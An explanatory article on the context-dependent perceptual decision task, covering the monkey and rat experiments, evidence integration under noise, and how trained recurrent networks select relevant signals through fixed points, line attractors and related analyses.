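# The context-dependent perceptual decision task: how trained neural networks select and integrate noisy evidence

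## The task, its noise and the networks trained on it

The context-dependent perceptual decision task tests how a brain or an artificial network acts on one of two noisy signals presented together while ignoring the other. The signals might be, for example, the direction in which a cloud of dots drifts and the colour of most of the dots. A cue indicates which signal determines the correct answer, and the subject picks one of two responses. The same dots may require the opposite response on the next trial if the cue changes.

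Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaque monkeys on the task and recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select eye movements. They then trained a recurrent neural network (RNN) on the same problem. The units of an RNN feed back on one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity the moment before. They analysed the trained network and used it to propose how the prefrontal cortex selects the relevant signal. Other groups have since trained or built networks that solve the task in different ways, and neuroscientists still disagree about which of these ways animals use.

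### One trial, for a monkey and for a rat

A trial began when the monkey fixed its gaze on a point on a screen. The point's shape and colour indicated whether the trial was about motion or colour. Two targets appeared after 0.3 seconds, and the dots appeared 0.35 seconds later. The dots moved for 0.75 seconds and vanished. After a delay of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, the fixation point disappeared, which signalled the monkey to make a saccade, a fast eye movement, to one of the targets. On motion trials, the monkey earned a reward for choosing the target in the prevalent direction of motion. On colour trials, it earned a reward for choosing the target that matched the prevalent colour of the dots.

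The experimenters controlled the difficulty through coherence, the signed strength of a signal. The sign indicates which choice the signal favours, and the size indicates how strongly. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) describes motion coherence as the fraction of dots that move the same way while the rest move at random. Colour coherence similarly depends on how many dots are red and how many are green. For the first monkey, the motion coherences averaged 5, 15 and 50%, and the colour coherences 6, 18 and 50%, each with either sign. The six levels of motion and six of colour give 36 kinds of stimulus, or 72 conditions with the two cues.

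Motion and colour varied at random from trial to trial, so they favoured different targets on about half of the trials. These conflicting trials test selection, because a monkey that followed the wrong signal would answer wrongly. Both monkeys managed them. Over 163,187 trials from one monkey and 123,550 from the other, choices depended strongly on the relevant evidence (the signal that the cue picks out) and weakly on the irrelevant evidence.

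Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, adapted the task for rats, using sounds instead of visual stimuli. A one-second cue of sound and lights signaled the context. The rat then held its nose in a central port and listened to 1.3 seconds of very short tones, 40 per second on average. Each tone came from a speaker on the left or right and was either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In the location context, the rat earned water by turning to the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if high tones outnumbered low ones and left otherwise. Each context lasted at least 30 trials, and the context switched about 15 times per session on average. Trained rats adjusted within four trials of a switch.

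The tones lasted 5 milliseconds each and came at random times, which the computer recorded. Pagan and colleagues could therefore, in principle, work out how each tone affected the brain and the choice, and they used this to argue that individual rats solve the task in different ways. Isolating the effect of each piece of evidence is harder with a cloud of dots, because the evidence arrives continuously.

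### Noise and the need to sum evidence

Selection would be a much simpler problem if the signals were clean. To see what noise does, suppose that each time step delivers one draw from a normal distribution with mean $c$, the coherence, and standard deviation $s$. A subject who answers from a single draw is right when the draw happens to have the same sign as $c$. A subject who adds up $T$ independent draws gets a total with mean $cT$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{T}$. The signal in the total grows in proportion to $T$ and the noise only with its square root, so the chance of a correct answer is

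$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{T}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

In the version of the task in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), the noise has $s = 1$ and the weakest coherence other than zero is 0.1. With these values one step gives 54% correct, hardly better than a coin toss. Seventy-five steps, which would be one every 10 milliseconds while the monkey's dots are on, give about 81%. The same formula for that paper's other coherences gives:

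| Coherence | 1 step | 10 steps | 75 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54% | 62% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A subject can do no better than add up the draws. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) review the standard argument for this in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli*. It rests on the sequential probability ratio test, which takes the logarithm of how much more probable each draw $y$ is under one answer than under the other, and keeps a running total. If the two answers correspond to means of $+c$ and $-c$, the logarithm for one draw is $2cy/s^2$, a constant times the draw, so the running total is proportional to the sum of the draws. The subject doesn't need to know how strong the signal is on a given trial, because the sign of the sum is the best guess for any strength as long as positive and negative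 coherences are equally common. When the subject can choose when to stop, the test ends as soon as the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Psychologists know the continuous form of this test as the diffusion decision model, a random walk with a drift between two bounds.

Suppose selection is slightly imperfect, so that a tenth of the irrelevant signal gets into the sum. If the relevant coherence is 0.1 and the irrelevant coherence is 0.5 in the opposite direction, the mean of each draw drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the noise hardly changes, and accuracy after 75 steps falls from about 81% to about 67%. If all of the irrelevant signal got in, the subject would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

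Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a leak, though, because the leak raises accuracy to about 90% when the irrelevant signal agrees with the relevant one. Averaged over agreeing and conflicting trials, the subject scores about 78%, only roughly two points below perfect selection. This is a good reason to plot choices against the irrelevant coherence, as Mante and colleagues did for both monkeys, instead of relying on the percentage correct.

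### The version given to networks

Mante and colleagues replaced the visual display with two numbers, one for motion and one for colour, which their network received at every time step. Each number was drawn afresh from a normal distribution whose mean was that signal's coherence on the trial. Two further inputs indicated the context, one set to 1 and the other to 0. A single output, a weighted sum of the activity of all the units, replaced the eye movement. At the end of the stimulus, this output had to be +1 if the relevant evidence favoured choice 1 and −1 if it favoured choice 2.

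For example, on a trial with motion at 0.12, colour at −0.5 and the motion context on, the inputs have means of 0.12, −0.5, 1 and 0, and the target is +1. Swapping the last two means turns on the colour context instead and changes the target to −1, although the motion and colour means stay the same.

Mante and colleagues set the input noise so that the trained network's accuracy on the relevant signal roughly matched the monkeys', which makes the match in difficulty a design choice. The context inputs did not change the strength of the sensory inputs, so training could not teach the network to weaken the irrelevant signal before it reached the network, although sensory areas in a brain might do this.

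Later work keeps the outline and changes the details:

| Network | Context | Coherences | Sensory input during a trial | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mante and colleagues | two inputs, 0 or 1 | ±0.03, ±0.12, ±0.5 (in tests) | new random draw at each step | one output, +1 or −1 |
| *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) | two inputs, 0 or 1 | ±0.009, ±0.036, ±0.15 | constant once switched on | sign of one output |
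| *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* | one input, +1 or −1 | 0, ±0.1, ±0.25, ±0.5 | coherence plus noise with $s = 1$ | two outputs, one per choice |

The column on sensory input matters most. If the input is constant, its first value already has the right sign, so a network can answer correctly without adding anything up. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) begins with a basic discrimination in which the network only has to respond to the cued feature, then adds inputs that fluctuate in time, so the network must also average out the fluctuations. Results from one variant don't necessarily apply to the other.

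### The network equation and its training

Each unit of the network has an activation $x_i$ and a firing rate $r_i$. In the form that Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, use, with a time constant $\tau$ written out, the activation follows

$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_k J_{ik}\,r_k + \sum_k B_{ik}\,u_k, \qquad r_i = h(x_i).$$

The first term on the right pulls the unit back towards rest. The second sums the unit's input from all the other units through the recurrent connections $J$, and the third adds the external inputs $u$, here motion, colour and context, through the input connections $B$. The function $h$ turns activation into firing rate. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear around zero and flattens at −1 and +1. The output is a weighted sum $z = \sum_i w_i r_i$.

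A computer simulates this in small steps. If $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds and a step lasts 10, a unit keeps 90% of its activation at each step and takes the remaining 10% from its current input. A unit with no recurrent connections therefore adds up evidence, but each draw fades by a tenth per step, so after 75 steps only the last couple of hundred milliseconds count for much. For a coherence of 0.1 and noise of 1, its accuracy is about 67%, the same loss as from the leak above. Single units with a time constant of this order lose evidence too quickly for the task, so the connections between them have to preserve it for longer.

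The connections start out random. Training then needs a measure of error, the loss. For a trial that ends at time $T$ a simple loss is $\tfrac12 (z_T - z_{\text{target}})^2$, averaged over many trials. Gradient descent works out, for every connection, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then changes the connection a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

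where $\theta$ stands for any trainable number in the network and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Repeated over thousands of trials, this turns a random network into one that performs the task.

In a recurrent network a connection influences the output many times over, because it acts at every step. Backpropagation through time therefore unrolls the network, treating the 75 time steps as 75 layers that share the same connections, and passes the error back from the last layer to the first. Yang and Wang show that when the units are linear, each step back multiplies the error signal by the transposed recurrent matrix. If this shrinks the signal by a tenth per step, about 0.04% of it is left by the start of the trial, whereas growth of a tenth per step makes it more than a thousand times larger. A network that loses early evidence is therefore hard to train to keep it, which is partly why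 researchers long found recurrent networks difficult to train. Better starting connections and better optimisers have eased the problem. Mante and colleagues used a method by James Martens and Ilya Sutskever that takes into account the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

The loss in the 2013 study depended only on the output in the last time bin of the trial. It did not include anything about neurons, monkeys or how to select the evidence. This approach is appealing because the experimenter specifies a problem and training finds a solution, but the experimenter does not then know how the trained network solves the problem.

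### State space, fixed points and linearisation

Researchers usually analyze the network as a dynamical system. The network's activity at any moment is a point in its state space, which has one axis for each unit. As the activity changes over a trial, the point traces a path called a trajectory. The state space of a network with 100 or 256 units has too many dimensions to draw, so researchers plot the few directions in which the trajectories differ most.

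A fixed point is a state in which the network stays if its input is constant and nothing disturbs it. If the network returns to that state after a small push in any direction, the point is stable and is also called an attractor. If it returns after small pushes in some directions but moves away after pushes in others, the point is a saddle.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

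$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 - x_2.$$

Both rates of change are zero at three points: $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$. The last two are attractors. The origin is a saddle, and states that start slightly to opposite sides of it end up at different attractors, so the system can already make a crude decision.

We can find out what happens near such a point by linearisation, which replaces the nonlinear equations with the linear ones that match them best there. If $F(x)$ is the rate of change at state $x$, then close to a fixed point $x^*$ a small displacement $\delta x$ changes at approximately the rate $F'(x^*)\,\delta x$. Here $F'(x^*)$ is the Jacobian, the table of how much each variable's rate of change depends on each variable. At the origin of the example, the Jacobian has the rows $(0, 1)$ and $(\tfrac12, -1)$.

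Along an eigenvector of this matrix, the linear system moves the state directly away from the point or directly towards it, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are about +0.37 and −1.37, so a displacement along the first eigenvector grows and a displacement along the second shrinks, which makes the point a saddle.

In a large network nobody can read the fixed points off the equations. Sussillo and Barak search for them numerically, by minimising

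$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2,$$

which is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. They begin the search from many states that the network actually passes through while it performs its task. Small but non-zero minima are useful too. They call these slow points, and linearisation works around them nearly as well, because the state drifts so little in the time that matters. In a network of 1,000 units which they had trained to store three bits, the search turned up 26 fixed points. Eight of them were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles through which the network passed on its way from one memory to the next. Nobody had designed these saddles.

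For a trained RNN the Jacobian (with $\tau = 1$) has the entries

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = -\delta_{ij} + J_{ij}\,h'(x_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The connections $J$ stay the same after training, but the slopes $h'(x_j)$ depend on where each unit sits on its curve. A unit that the context input has pushed onto the flat part of its curve passes on almost nothing, whatever its connections. This is how a constant cue can change the way a network with frozen connections responds to everything else, and it is why Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points twice, once with each context input on.

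### Eigenvectors in a circuit of two units

The difference between right and left eigenvectors is the one piece of linear algebra that the later disputes can't do without, and it is easiest to see in a very small circuit. Shvartsman and colleagues review a model with two groups of neurons, one for each choice. Each group decays towards rest at a rate $\lambda$, and each inhibits the other with strength $\rho$. Without the inputs and the noise,

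$$\dot r_1 = -\lambda r_1 - \rho r_2, \qquad \dot r_2 = -\lambda r_2 - \rho r_1,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure activity relative to rest, so that they can be negative.

The state of the two groups is a point in a plane. When it is displaced along $(1,1)$, both groups are above rest and inhibit each other, so the displacement decays quickly, with eigenvalue $-(\lambda+\rho)$. When it is displaced along $(1,-1)$, the first group is above rest and the second is below. The second group then inhibits the first less than usual, which helps keep the first above rest, so the displacement decays slowly, with eigenvalue $\rho-\lambda$.

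If $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are both 1, this second eigenvalue is zero and the difference between the two groups stays where the last input left it, so the circuit adds up evidence perfectly. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the difference shrinks by about a tenth per unit of time, as the isolated unit's activity did above. If $\rho$ is 1.1, the difference grows without further input, so the earliest evidence outweighs everything after it, which also lowers accuracy.

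With $\lambda = \rho = 1$ as before, a brief pulse to the first group moves the state from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The part of the activity common to both groups then decays, and the state settles at $(0.5, -0.5)$, the nearest point on the line $r_1 + r_2 = 0$.

The guess fails once the connections are lopsided. Take

$$\dot r_1 = -0.5\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad \dot r_2 = -1.5\,(r_1 + r_2).$$

The fixed points still form the line $r_1 + r_2 = 0$, but the second group now moves three times as fast as the first, so the state returns to the line at a slant. A pulse to $(1,0)$ ends at $(0.75, -0.75)$. A pulse to $(0,-1)$, which favours the same choice by pushing the second group down, ends at $(0.25, -0.25)$. The first pulse ends up three times as far along the line as the second, even though the nearest point on the line was $(0.5,-0.5)$ for both.

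The quantity $0.75\,r_1 - 0.25\,r_2$ determines where the state ends up. While the state slides, the changes in the two terms cancel exactly, so the value right after the pulse is also the final value. That value is 0.75 for the first pulse and 0.25 for the second. A push in the direction $(1,3)$ has a value of zero, so the state returns to where it started.

The weights $(0.75, -0.25)$ are the circuit's left eigenvector for the eigenvalue zero, and the direction $(1,-1)$ of the line is the right eigenvector. The names refer to the side on which the vector multiplies the matrix. The two point the same way in a circuit with symmetric connections, but nothing in training requires that symmetry, so they can differ in a trained network.

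Pagan and colleagues give the general version for any number of units. The state can be written as a weighted sum of right eigenvectors, and each coefficient $e_j$ then changes independently of the others, as $e_j(t) = e_j(0)\,e^{\lambda_j t}$. The coefficients with negative eigenvalues decay to zero, and the one with eigenvalue zero stays constant. Let $\mathbf{i}$ be the input vector, the direction in which a pulse of evidence first pushes the state, and let $\mathbf{s}$ be the left eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, called the selection vector. The final movement along the line is then $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is scaled so that its dot product with a unit vector along the line is 1.

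One can linearise a network in terms of its activations $x$ or its firing rates $r$. Pagan and colleagues found that this choice affects which changes between contexts an analysis can detect.

### Line attractors

The line $r_1 + r_2 = 0$ in the two-unit circuit is a line attractor, a row of fixed points. The state returns to the row after a push away from it, while a push along the row moves the state to another fixed point. The linear system at each fixed point has one zero eigenvalue, whose right eigenvector points along the row, and all its other eigenvalues have negative real parts. Without input, the state can stay at any position along the row, so the circuit can store a continuously varying quantity, whereas separate attractors can only store one of a few alternatives.

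Yang and Wang give an example from a different experiment, in which a subject feels two vibrations a few seconds apart and reports which one had the higher frequency. In a network trained on this task, the state between the vibrations settles at a different point for each first frequency, and these points lie approximately in a line.

The line attractors in trained networks are always approximate. A perfect line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero all along a continuous line, and a small error in the connections destroys it. Researchers instead find a chain of fixed or slow points whose largest eigenvalue is close to zero. How close it has to be depends on how long the memory must last. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds and an eigenvalue of −0.01 (in units of one over the time constant), a stored total loses about 7% over the 750 milliseconds that the dots are shown, which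 would hardly affect behaviour. With an eigenvalue of −0.1, it loses about half.

Noise in training strongly affects whether such a chain appears. Mante and colleagues trained an additional network only on high-coherence signals and without internal noise. It developed a saddle in place of the approximate line attractor of their main model. Once the state left the saddle, it moved quickly to one of two attractors, and its endpoint for a given choice was the same at every coherence. That network could choose based on the initial evidence, so it did not need to keep a graded total.

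## Why the task became a standard test

Researchers keep returning to the task mainly because the same dots can require opposite answers in the two contexts, so a network must use the cue. Even the network that Mante and colleagues trained without noise had to use it.

### No fixed weighted sum solves it

Write $m$ and $c$ for the motion and colour signals, and suppose that a subject adds them with fixed weights and then adds a contribution from the cue:

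$$z = a\,m + b\,c + g.$$

Here $g$ is $g_M$ in the motion context and $g_C$ in the colour context. The subject picks choice 1 if $z$ is positive and choice 2 if it is negative. For the stimulus $(m,c) = (+1,-1)$, the correct answer is choice 1 in the motion context and choice 2 in the colour context, so

$$a - b + g_M > 0, \qquad a - b + g_C < 0, \qquad \text{and therefore } g_M > g_C.$$

For the stimulus $(-1,+1)$, the correct answers swap:

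$$-a + b + g_M < 0, \qquad -a + b + g_C > 0, \qquad \text{and therefore } g_M < g_C.$$

The two cannot both hold, so no weights work. Moving the threshold away from zero doesn't help, because it shifts $g_M$ and $g_C$ by the same amount.

A recurrent network whose units respond linearly has the same limitation. Its output is a weighted sum of all the input it has received, so with steady signals it reduces to the formula above. Any network that performs the task must therefore use nonlinearity in its units' responses, which gives researchers something specific to look for.

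A fixed sum can still come close. Suppose each signal is either +1 or −1, and the rule is $z = 3m + 2c$, with 2 subtracted in the colour context. This rule fails on only one of the eight combinations of stimulus and context, the stimulus $(-1,+1)$ in the colour context. A network can therefore score 87.5% on clean signals without any selection, so an experimenter has to check the conflicting stimuli in both contexts.

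Two nonlinear units are enough to fix the problem. Let $\kappa$ be +1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context, and let

$$z = \max(0,\, m + \kappa) + \max(0,\, c - \kappa) - 1.$$

In the motion context, the colour unit receives $c - 1$, which is never positive if the signals stay between −1 and +1, so the unit is silent and $z$ equals $m$. In the colour context, the motion unit is silent and $z$ equals $c$. Selecting between clean signals is easy enough that many mechanisms could do it, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence of which one a network or an animal uses.

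### Selection and integration in one trial

The older experiments with moving dots had no cue, so they tested integration but not selection. In the network version, as Yang and Wang describe it, the input is a stream of noisy numbers and the network reports the sign of their average. A task with a cue and two clean signals would leave out integration. The context-dependent task requires both selection and integration within the same second, so researchers can ask whether the brain filters the evidence before adding it up or does both in one circuit.

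Because the best possible score is known, a large failure to select the right signal or to integrate it over time shows up in the score. In the version in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, the stimulus lasts 40 steps, so a perfect subject would be right on about 74%, 94% and 99.9% of trials at the three non-zero coherences, an average of 89%. The average would be about 61% for a subject that selected perfectly but answered from a single step, and about 70% for one that added up the evidence perfectly but picked the signal to follow at random. The ten networks that Shreya Saha, Benjamin Bergen and Meenakshi Khosla trained for that paper averaged 87.5% in the motion context and 87.1% in the colour context, so they select and integrate almost as well as possible.

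### Few inputs, and recordings to compare with

The network version of the task has two input signals, motion and colour, along with a context cue, and its original form has a single output. The cue stays constant during a trial, so with the signals switched off the network is a fixed dynamical system in each context, and an analyst has only two systems to map. Motion and colour vary independently, so a regression can separate their effects on each unit.

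Mante and colleagues relied on this in a method called targeted dimensionality reduction. They regressed each unit's activity on choice, motion coherence, colour coherence and context. For each variable, the coefficients across all units form a direction in state space, and they made the four directions perpendicular to one another. They could check the method on their trained network because they knew its true input connections. The choice direction closely matched the line attractor, and the context direction matched the context inputs. The motion direction matched the motion input only when motion was irrelevant. When motion was relevant, it leaned strongly towards the choice axis, because the network was adding up the motion evidence along that axis. This would have been difficult to discover from real neurons, because nobody knew their true input connections.

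Animals can learn the task too, so researchers can compare a network's solution with a brain's. Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals in monkeys. Each multi-unit signal mixes the activity of several neurons near an electrode. The team recorded most of the neurons and signals in separate sessions and combined them into one population. Other groups have since reanalysed the recordings without training new monkeys. Examples include *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) and *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024).

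### The multi-task set

By 2016 the task was already a routine demonstration. In *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang showed that their training method worked on five well-known experiments, including this one. The others were a plain perceptual decision, the combination of two senses, the comparison of two remembered stimuli, and a sequence of eye movements.

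In 2019 Yang and colleagues published a set of 20 tasks for a single network to learn together. Two of them, ContextDM1 and ContextDM2, are versions of the context-dependent task (DM stands for decision-making). The inputs differ from those of 2013. Each of the two signals, now called modalities, arrives through a ring of 32 input units that represent directions around a circle. Two stimuli appear at once in different directions, each in both modalities. In ContextDM1 the network must indicate the direction of the stimulus that is stronger in modality 1 and ignore modality 2. ContextDM2 swaps the two modalities. The difference in strength between the two stimuli takes the place of coherence. A separate input unit for each task signals which one the network should perform.

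Other tasks in the set help researchers study what the context adds. DM1 requires the same comparison as ContextDM1 but presents stimuli in modality 1 alone, so the network has nothing to ignore. Another task requires the network to combine both modalities. Researchers still use the set; for example, the networks in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) learn it with the original design of 256 recurrent units.

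### Reducing a network to one variable

Researchers now test new methods for analysing networks on this task because they can compare their results with earlier findings. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 100-unit network. A preprint of the study appeared in 2025 as *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The study's authors include Valerio Mante, the first author of the 2013 paper.

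They had two complaints about the usual search for slow points. The analyst has to choose how slow counts as slow, and linearisation is only strictly valid near true fixed points. Their alternative starts at a true fixed point and takes the direction in which activity changes most slowly, or in which it grows. It then extends that direction into a curve through state space. Activity on the curve stays on it, and activity near the curve approaches it exponentially fast. This kind of curve, or surface in higher dimensions, is a spectral submanifold. A program fits its shape to simulated trajectories, and then fits a polynomial for the motion along it:

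$$\dot\eta = a_1\eta + a_2\eta^2 + a_3\eta^3 + a_4\eta^4 + a_5\eta^5,$$

where $\eta$ is the position on the curve. With the sensory input on, this single equation reproduced the paths of the 100-unit network with a normalised error of about 0.03.

The reduced model has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, with an unstable fixed point between them. Activity that starts on one side of the unstable point ends at choice 1, and activity that starts on the other side ends at choice 2. The relevant signal moves the unstable point. A simpler equation, $\dot\eta = \eta - \eta^3 + s$, behaves similarly to the fitted one. With $s = 0.1$, the unstable point lies at about −0.1, so activity that starts at zero rises towards 1.05. With $s = -0.1$, it lies at about +0.1, so activity that starts at zero falls towards −1.05.

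The real network changes from one situation to the other over a narrow range of the relevant signal, from about −0.015 to 0.020. In this range it passes through four bifurcations, signal values at which a stable and an unstable fixed point appear or vanish together. When the signal is exactly zero, there is a stable point near the starting state. Marraffa and colleagues argue that the line attractor described in 2013 is really the slow curve attached to this point, where activity drifts so slowly that it seems to stand still.

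They also found that the direction in which the input pushes the activity along the curve is not enough to predict the choice. For a relevant signal of 0.036, the input pushed the activity towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly because its starting state lay on the correct side of the boundary.

In their main analysis, Marraffa and colleagues held each signal constant throughout the trial, so the network did not need to integrate. They considered noise only as a small disturbance, whereas in other versions of the task the noise at each step is several times larger than the signal. Their reduced model is good evidence that one variable can describe how this network reaches a choice, but weaker evidence about how a network integrates noisy signals.

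### Separating motion from colour

Saha and colleagues used the task to test a method for finding modules, parts of a network that serve one function and not another. In networks with a hyperbolic tangent activation function, single units respond to mixtures of motion, colour and context, which could suggest that there are no modules. The study asked whether modules might instead exist as directions in state space.

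Their method learns a map that splits the state of a 256-unit network into a motion part, a colour part and a remainder. They then measured the network's accuracy in both contexts with the motion part set to zero at every step, and did the same for the colour part. The two functions are separable if removing either the motion or the colour part harms only decisions about that feature. Their index is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with a minimum of zero.

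Researchers compared three kinds of map. A permutation can only sort units into groups. A rotation can mix units, but the parts it finds are always perpendicular. A general linear map can find parts at any angle. The angle matters if, for example, motion lies along $(1,0)$ and colour along $(1,1)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes motion, but it also changes a colour signal of $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. If we instead write the state as a multiple of $(1,0)$ plus a multiple of $(1,1)$, we can delete the motion term and leave colour intact.

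Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for parts of every size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The general linear map, with 15 dimensions for each part, gave an index of 0.277. Removing the motion part cut motion accuracy by about 39%, roughly to the level of guessing, and reduced colour accuracy by less than 4%. Guessing is right half the time, so networks that start at 87% accuracy can lose only about 37 percentage points. An index of 0.277 is therefore about three-quarters of the largest value one could expect.

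Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible map could create such a split by itself. The learned maps scored 0.261 in this test, while random maps that stretched the state space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010.

They also tested the regression directions from targeted dimensionality reduction on the same networks. Activity along these directions predicted the motion and colour coherences well, explaining 77% and 76% of their variance, but removing any one direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. So a network may not need a direction even if an analyst can read the motion signal from it. The same caution applies to the monkey recordings, because Mante and colleagues found the motion and colour axes with the same kind of regression and could not remove an axis from a monkey's brain to test whether it was needed.

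In networks trained on 11 tasks from the multi-task set, the method could not separate the plain decision task (DM1) from the context-dependent one (ContextDM1). The highest index was 0.048, compared with 0.704 for two tasks that share no computation. This failure is expected, since the plain and context-dependent decisions seem to share much of their computation.

### The cost of moving a network

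Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, studied how training changes the activity patterns that a network can easily produce. They define the cost of a change in activity as the smallest total squared input that brings it about in a given time. In a network with symmetric connections, where every unit receives its own input, the cost of a unit-sized push along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, over one unit of time, is

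$$\frac{2\lambda}{e^{2\lambda} - 1}.$$

If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the cost is about 1. If $\lambda$ is −5, activity along the eigenvector decays while the input is still building it up, and the cost is about 10. The directions that can hold evidence therefore also have a low cost.

They trained 64-unit networks on five decision tasks from the multi-task set, including ContextDM1 and ContextDM2, using ten networks per task and three million trials per network. Before training, all directions required about the same effort. In all five tasks, the differences then grew steadily, so that some patterns required little effort and others a lot.

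However, each network learned only one task. A network trained only on ContextDM1 never has to switch, so it can permanently cut off modality 2, and the contradiction in the proof above never arises. The costs also spread out in the tasks that had no irrelevant evidence. The result concerns how training on a decision changes a network's connections, and it is little evidence about selection by context.

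### Limits of the test

Monkeys train on the task for months, whereas a person can follow an instruction such as "judge the colour" straight away. The recordings therefore show how expert animals select evidence, and long practice may have built a solution that the brain would not use for a new rule. Mante and colleagues analysed 80 sessions from one monkey and 60 from the other, with each animal averaging about 2,000 trials per session. The networks are experts too, but gradient descent uses the correct answer to adjust every connection, while a monkey only finds out whether it has earned a reward.

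The experimenter also makes the network's inputs by hand. Motion and colour arrive as separate numbers, although a brain has to extract both from the same dots. The cue usually stays on for the whole trial, so the standard version cannot show how a circuit remembers a rule and applies it later. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, instead trained networks to hold the rule over a delay of several seconds before using it. These networks developed sequences of activity and rotating trajectories, which resemble recordings from rodents and monkeys.

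Finally, the task has only two contexts. Mante and colleagues argue that their mechanism would extend easily to many inputs, but their network had only two signals to choose from, as do the tasks in the multi-task set. With two signals, small selection errors also look harmless. In the earlier example of a leak, one irrelevant signal shifted the evidence by half the size of a weak relevant signal. With nine such signals of random sign, the typical size of the combined leak is 0.15, which is larger than the weak signal, so a mechanism that is accurate enough for two signals could fail with ten.

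## The view that recurrent dynamics select the evidence

Before 2013, research on attention suggested that the brain filters out irrelevant signals early. On this view, neurons in sensory areas respond more weakly to an irrelevant signal, or fire less in step with one another, so little of it reaches the areas that make the decision. The prefrontal cortex helps control this filtering and receives evidence that has already been filtered. Mante and colleagues designed their experiment to test this idea, which they call early selection. They concluded that irrelevant evidence does reach the prefrontal cortex, and that the same circuit selects and integrates the relevant evidence.

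Mante et al. (2013) used the monkey recordings to reject early selection and two other explanations, then trained a network to find a mechanism that fit the recordings.

### From mixed neurons to four axes

The responses of single neurons revealed little about how the evidence was selected, because a typical neuron's firing rate depended on the coming choice, the context, the motion and the colour at once. Some of the 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals followed only one of these variables, but they did not form a separate group, since sensitivities varied continuously across nearly every combination of the variables.

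Targeted dimensionality reduction looks for the variables in the whole population instead. It has four steps.

1. For every unit $i$ and time $t$, fit a regression across trials $k$:

$$r_{i,t}(k) = \beta^{\text{choice}}_{i,t}\,\text{choice}(k) + \beta^{\text{motion}}_{i,t}\,\text{motion}(k) + \beta^{\text{colour}}_{i,t}\,\text{colour}(k) + \beta^{\text{context}}_{i,t}\,\text{context}(k) + \beta^{0}_{i,t}.$$

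2. Average each unit's response over the correct trials of each condition, and run a principal component analysis on the averages. This finds the directions in state space along which the averages vary most. Mante and colleagues kept the first 12 and treated the rest as noise.

3. For each variable, collect the coefficients of all the units into one vector and keep only the part that lies within those 12 directions. The vector changes over time, so pick one moment to represent it. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, a later study with the same kind of analysis, takes the moment when the vector is longest.

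4. Make the four vectors perpendicular, starting with choice, and plot the average responses along the resulting axes.

The regression uses wrong trials as well as correct ones. On correct trials the relevant evidence always points to the chosen target, which makes it hard to tell whether a neuron's activity follows the evidence or the choice.

For example, suppose one neuron's firing rate changes by 3 spikes per second with choice and by 1 with motion, and another's changes by 1 with choice and by 3 with motion. Each neuron responds to both variables, but the choice vector is $(3,1)$ and the motion vector is $(1,3)$, so their combined activity distinguishes a choice signal from a motion signal.

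The last step keeps $(3,1)$ as the choice direction and subtracts from $(1,3)$ the part that lies along it, which is $0.6 \times (3,1)$. This leaves $(-0.8, 2.4)$ as the motion direction. The method always makes the two axes perpendicular, so the right angle between them is not evidence about the brain. The fraction of the motion vector's length that remains after the subtraction is more informative. In this example it is about 80%, but it would be almost zero if motion and choice had produced nearly the same pattern of activity.

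Mante and colleagues checked the reliability of their results by splitting the trials at random into two halves and analysing each half separately. On average over 20 splits, the trajectories from one half explained 94% of the variance in the other half's trajectories, in both monkeys. They also estimated the motion, colour and context axes separately at each moment, and these time-varying axes captured about as much variance as the fixed ones.

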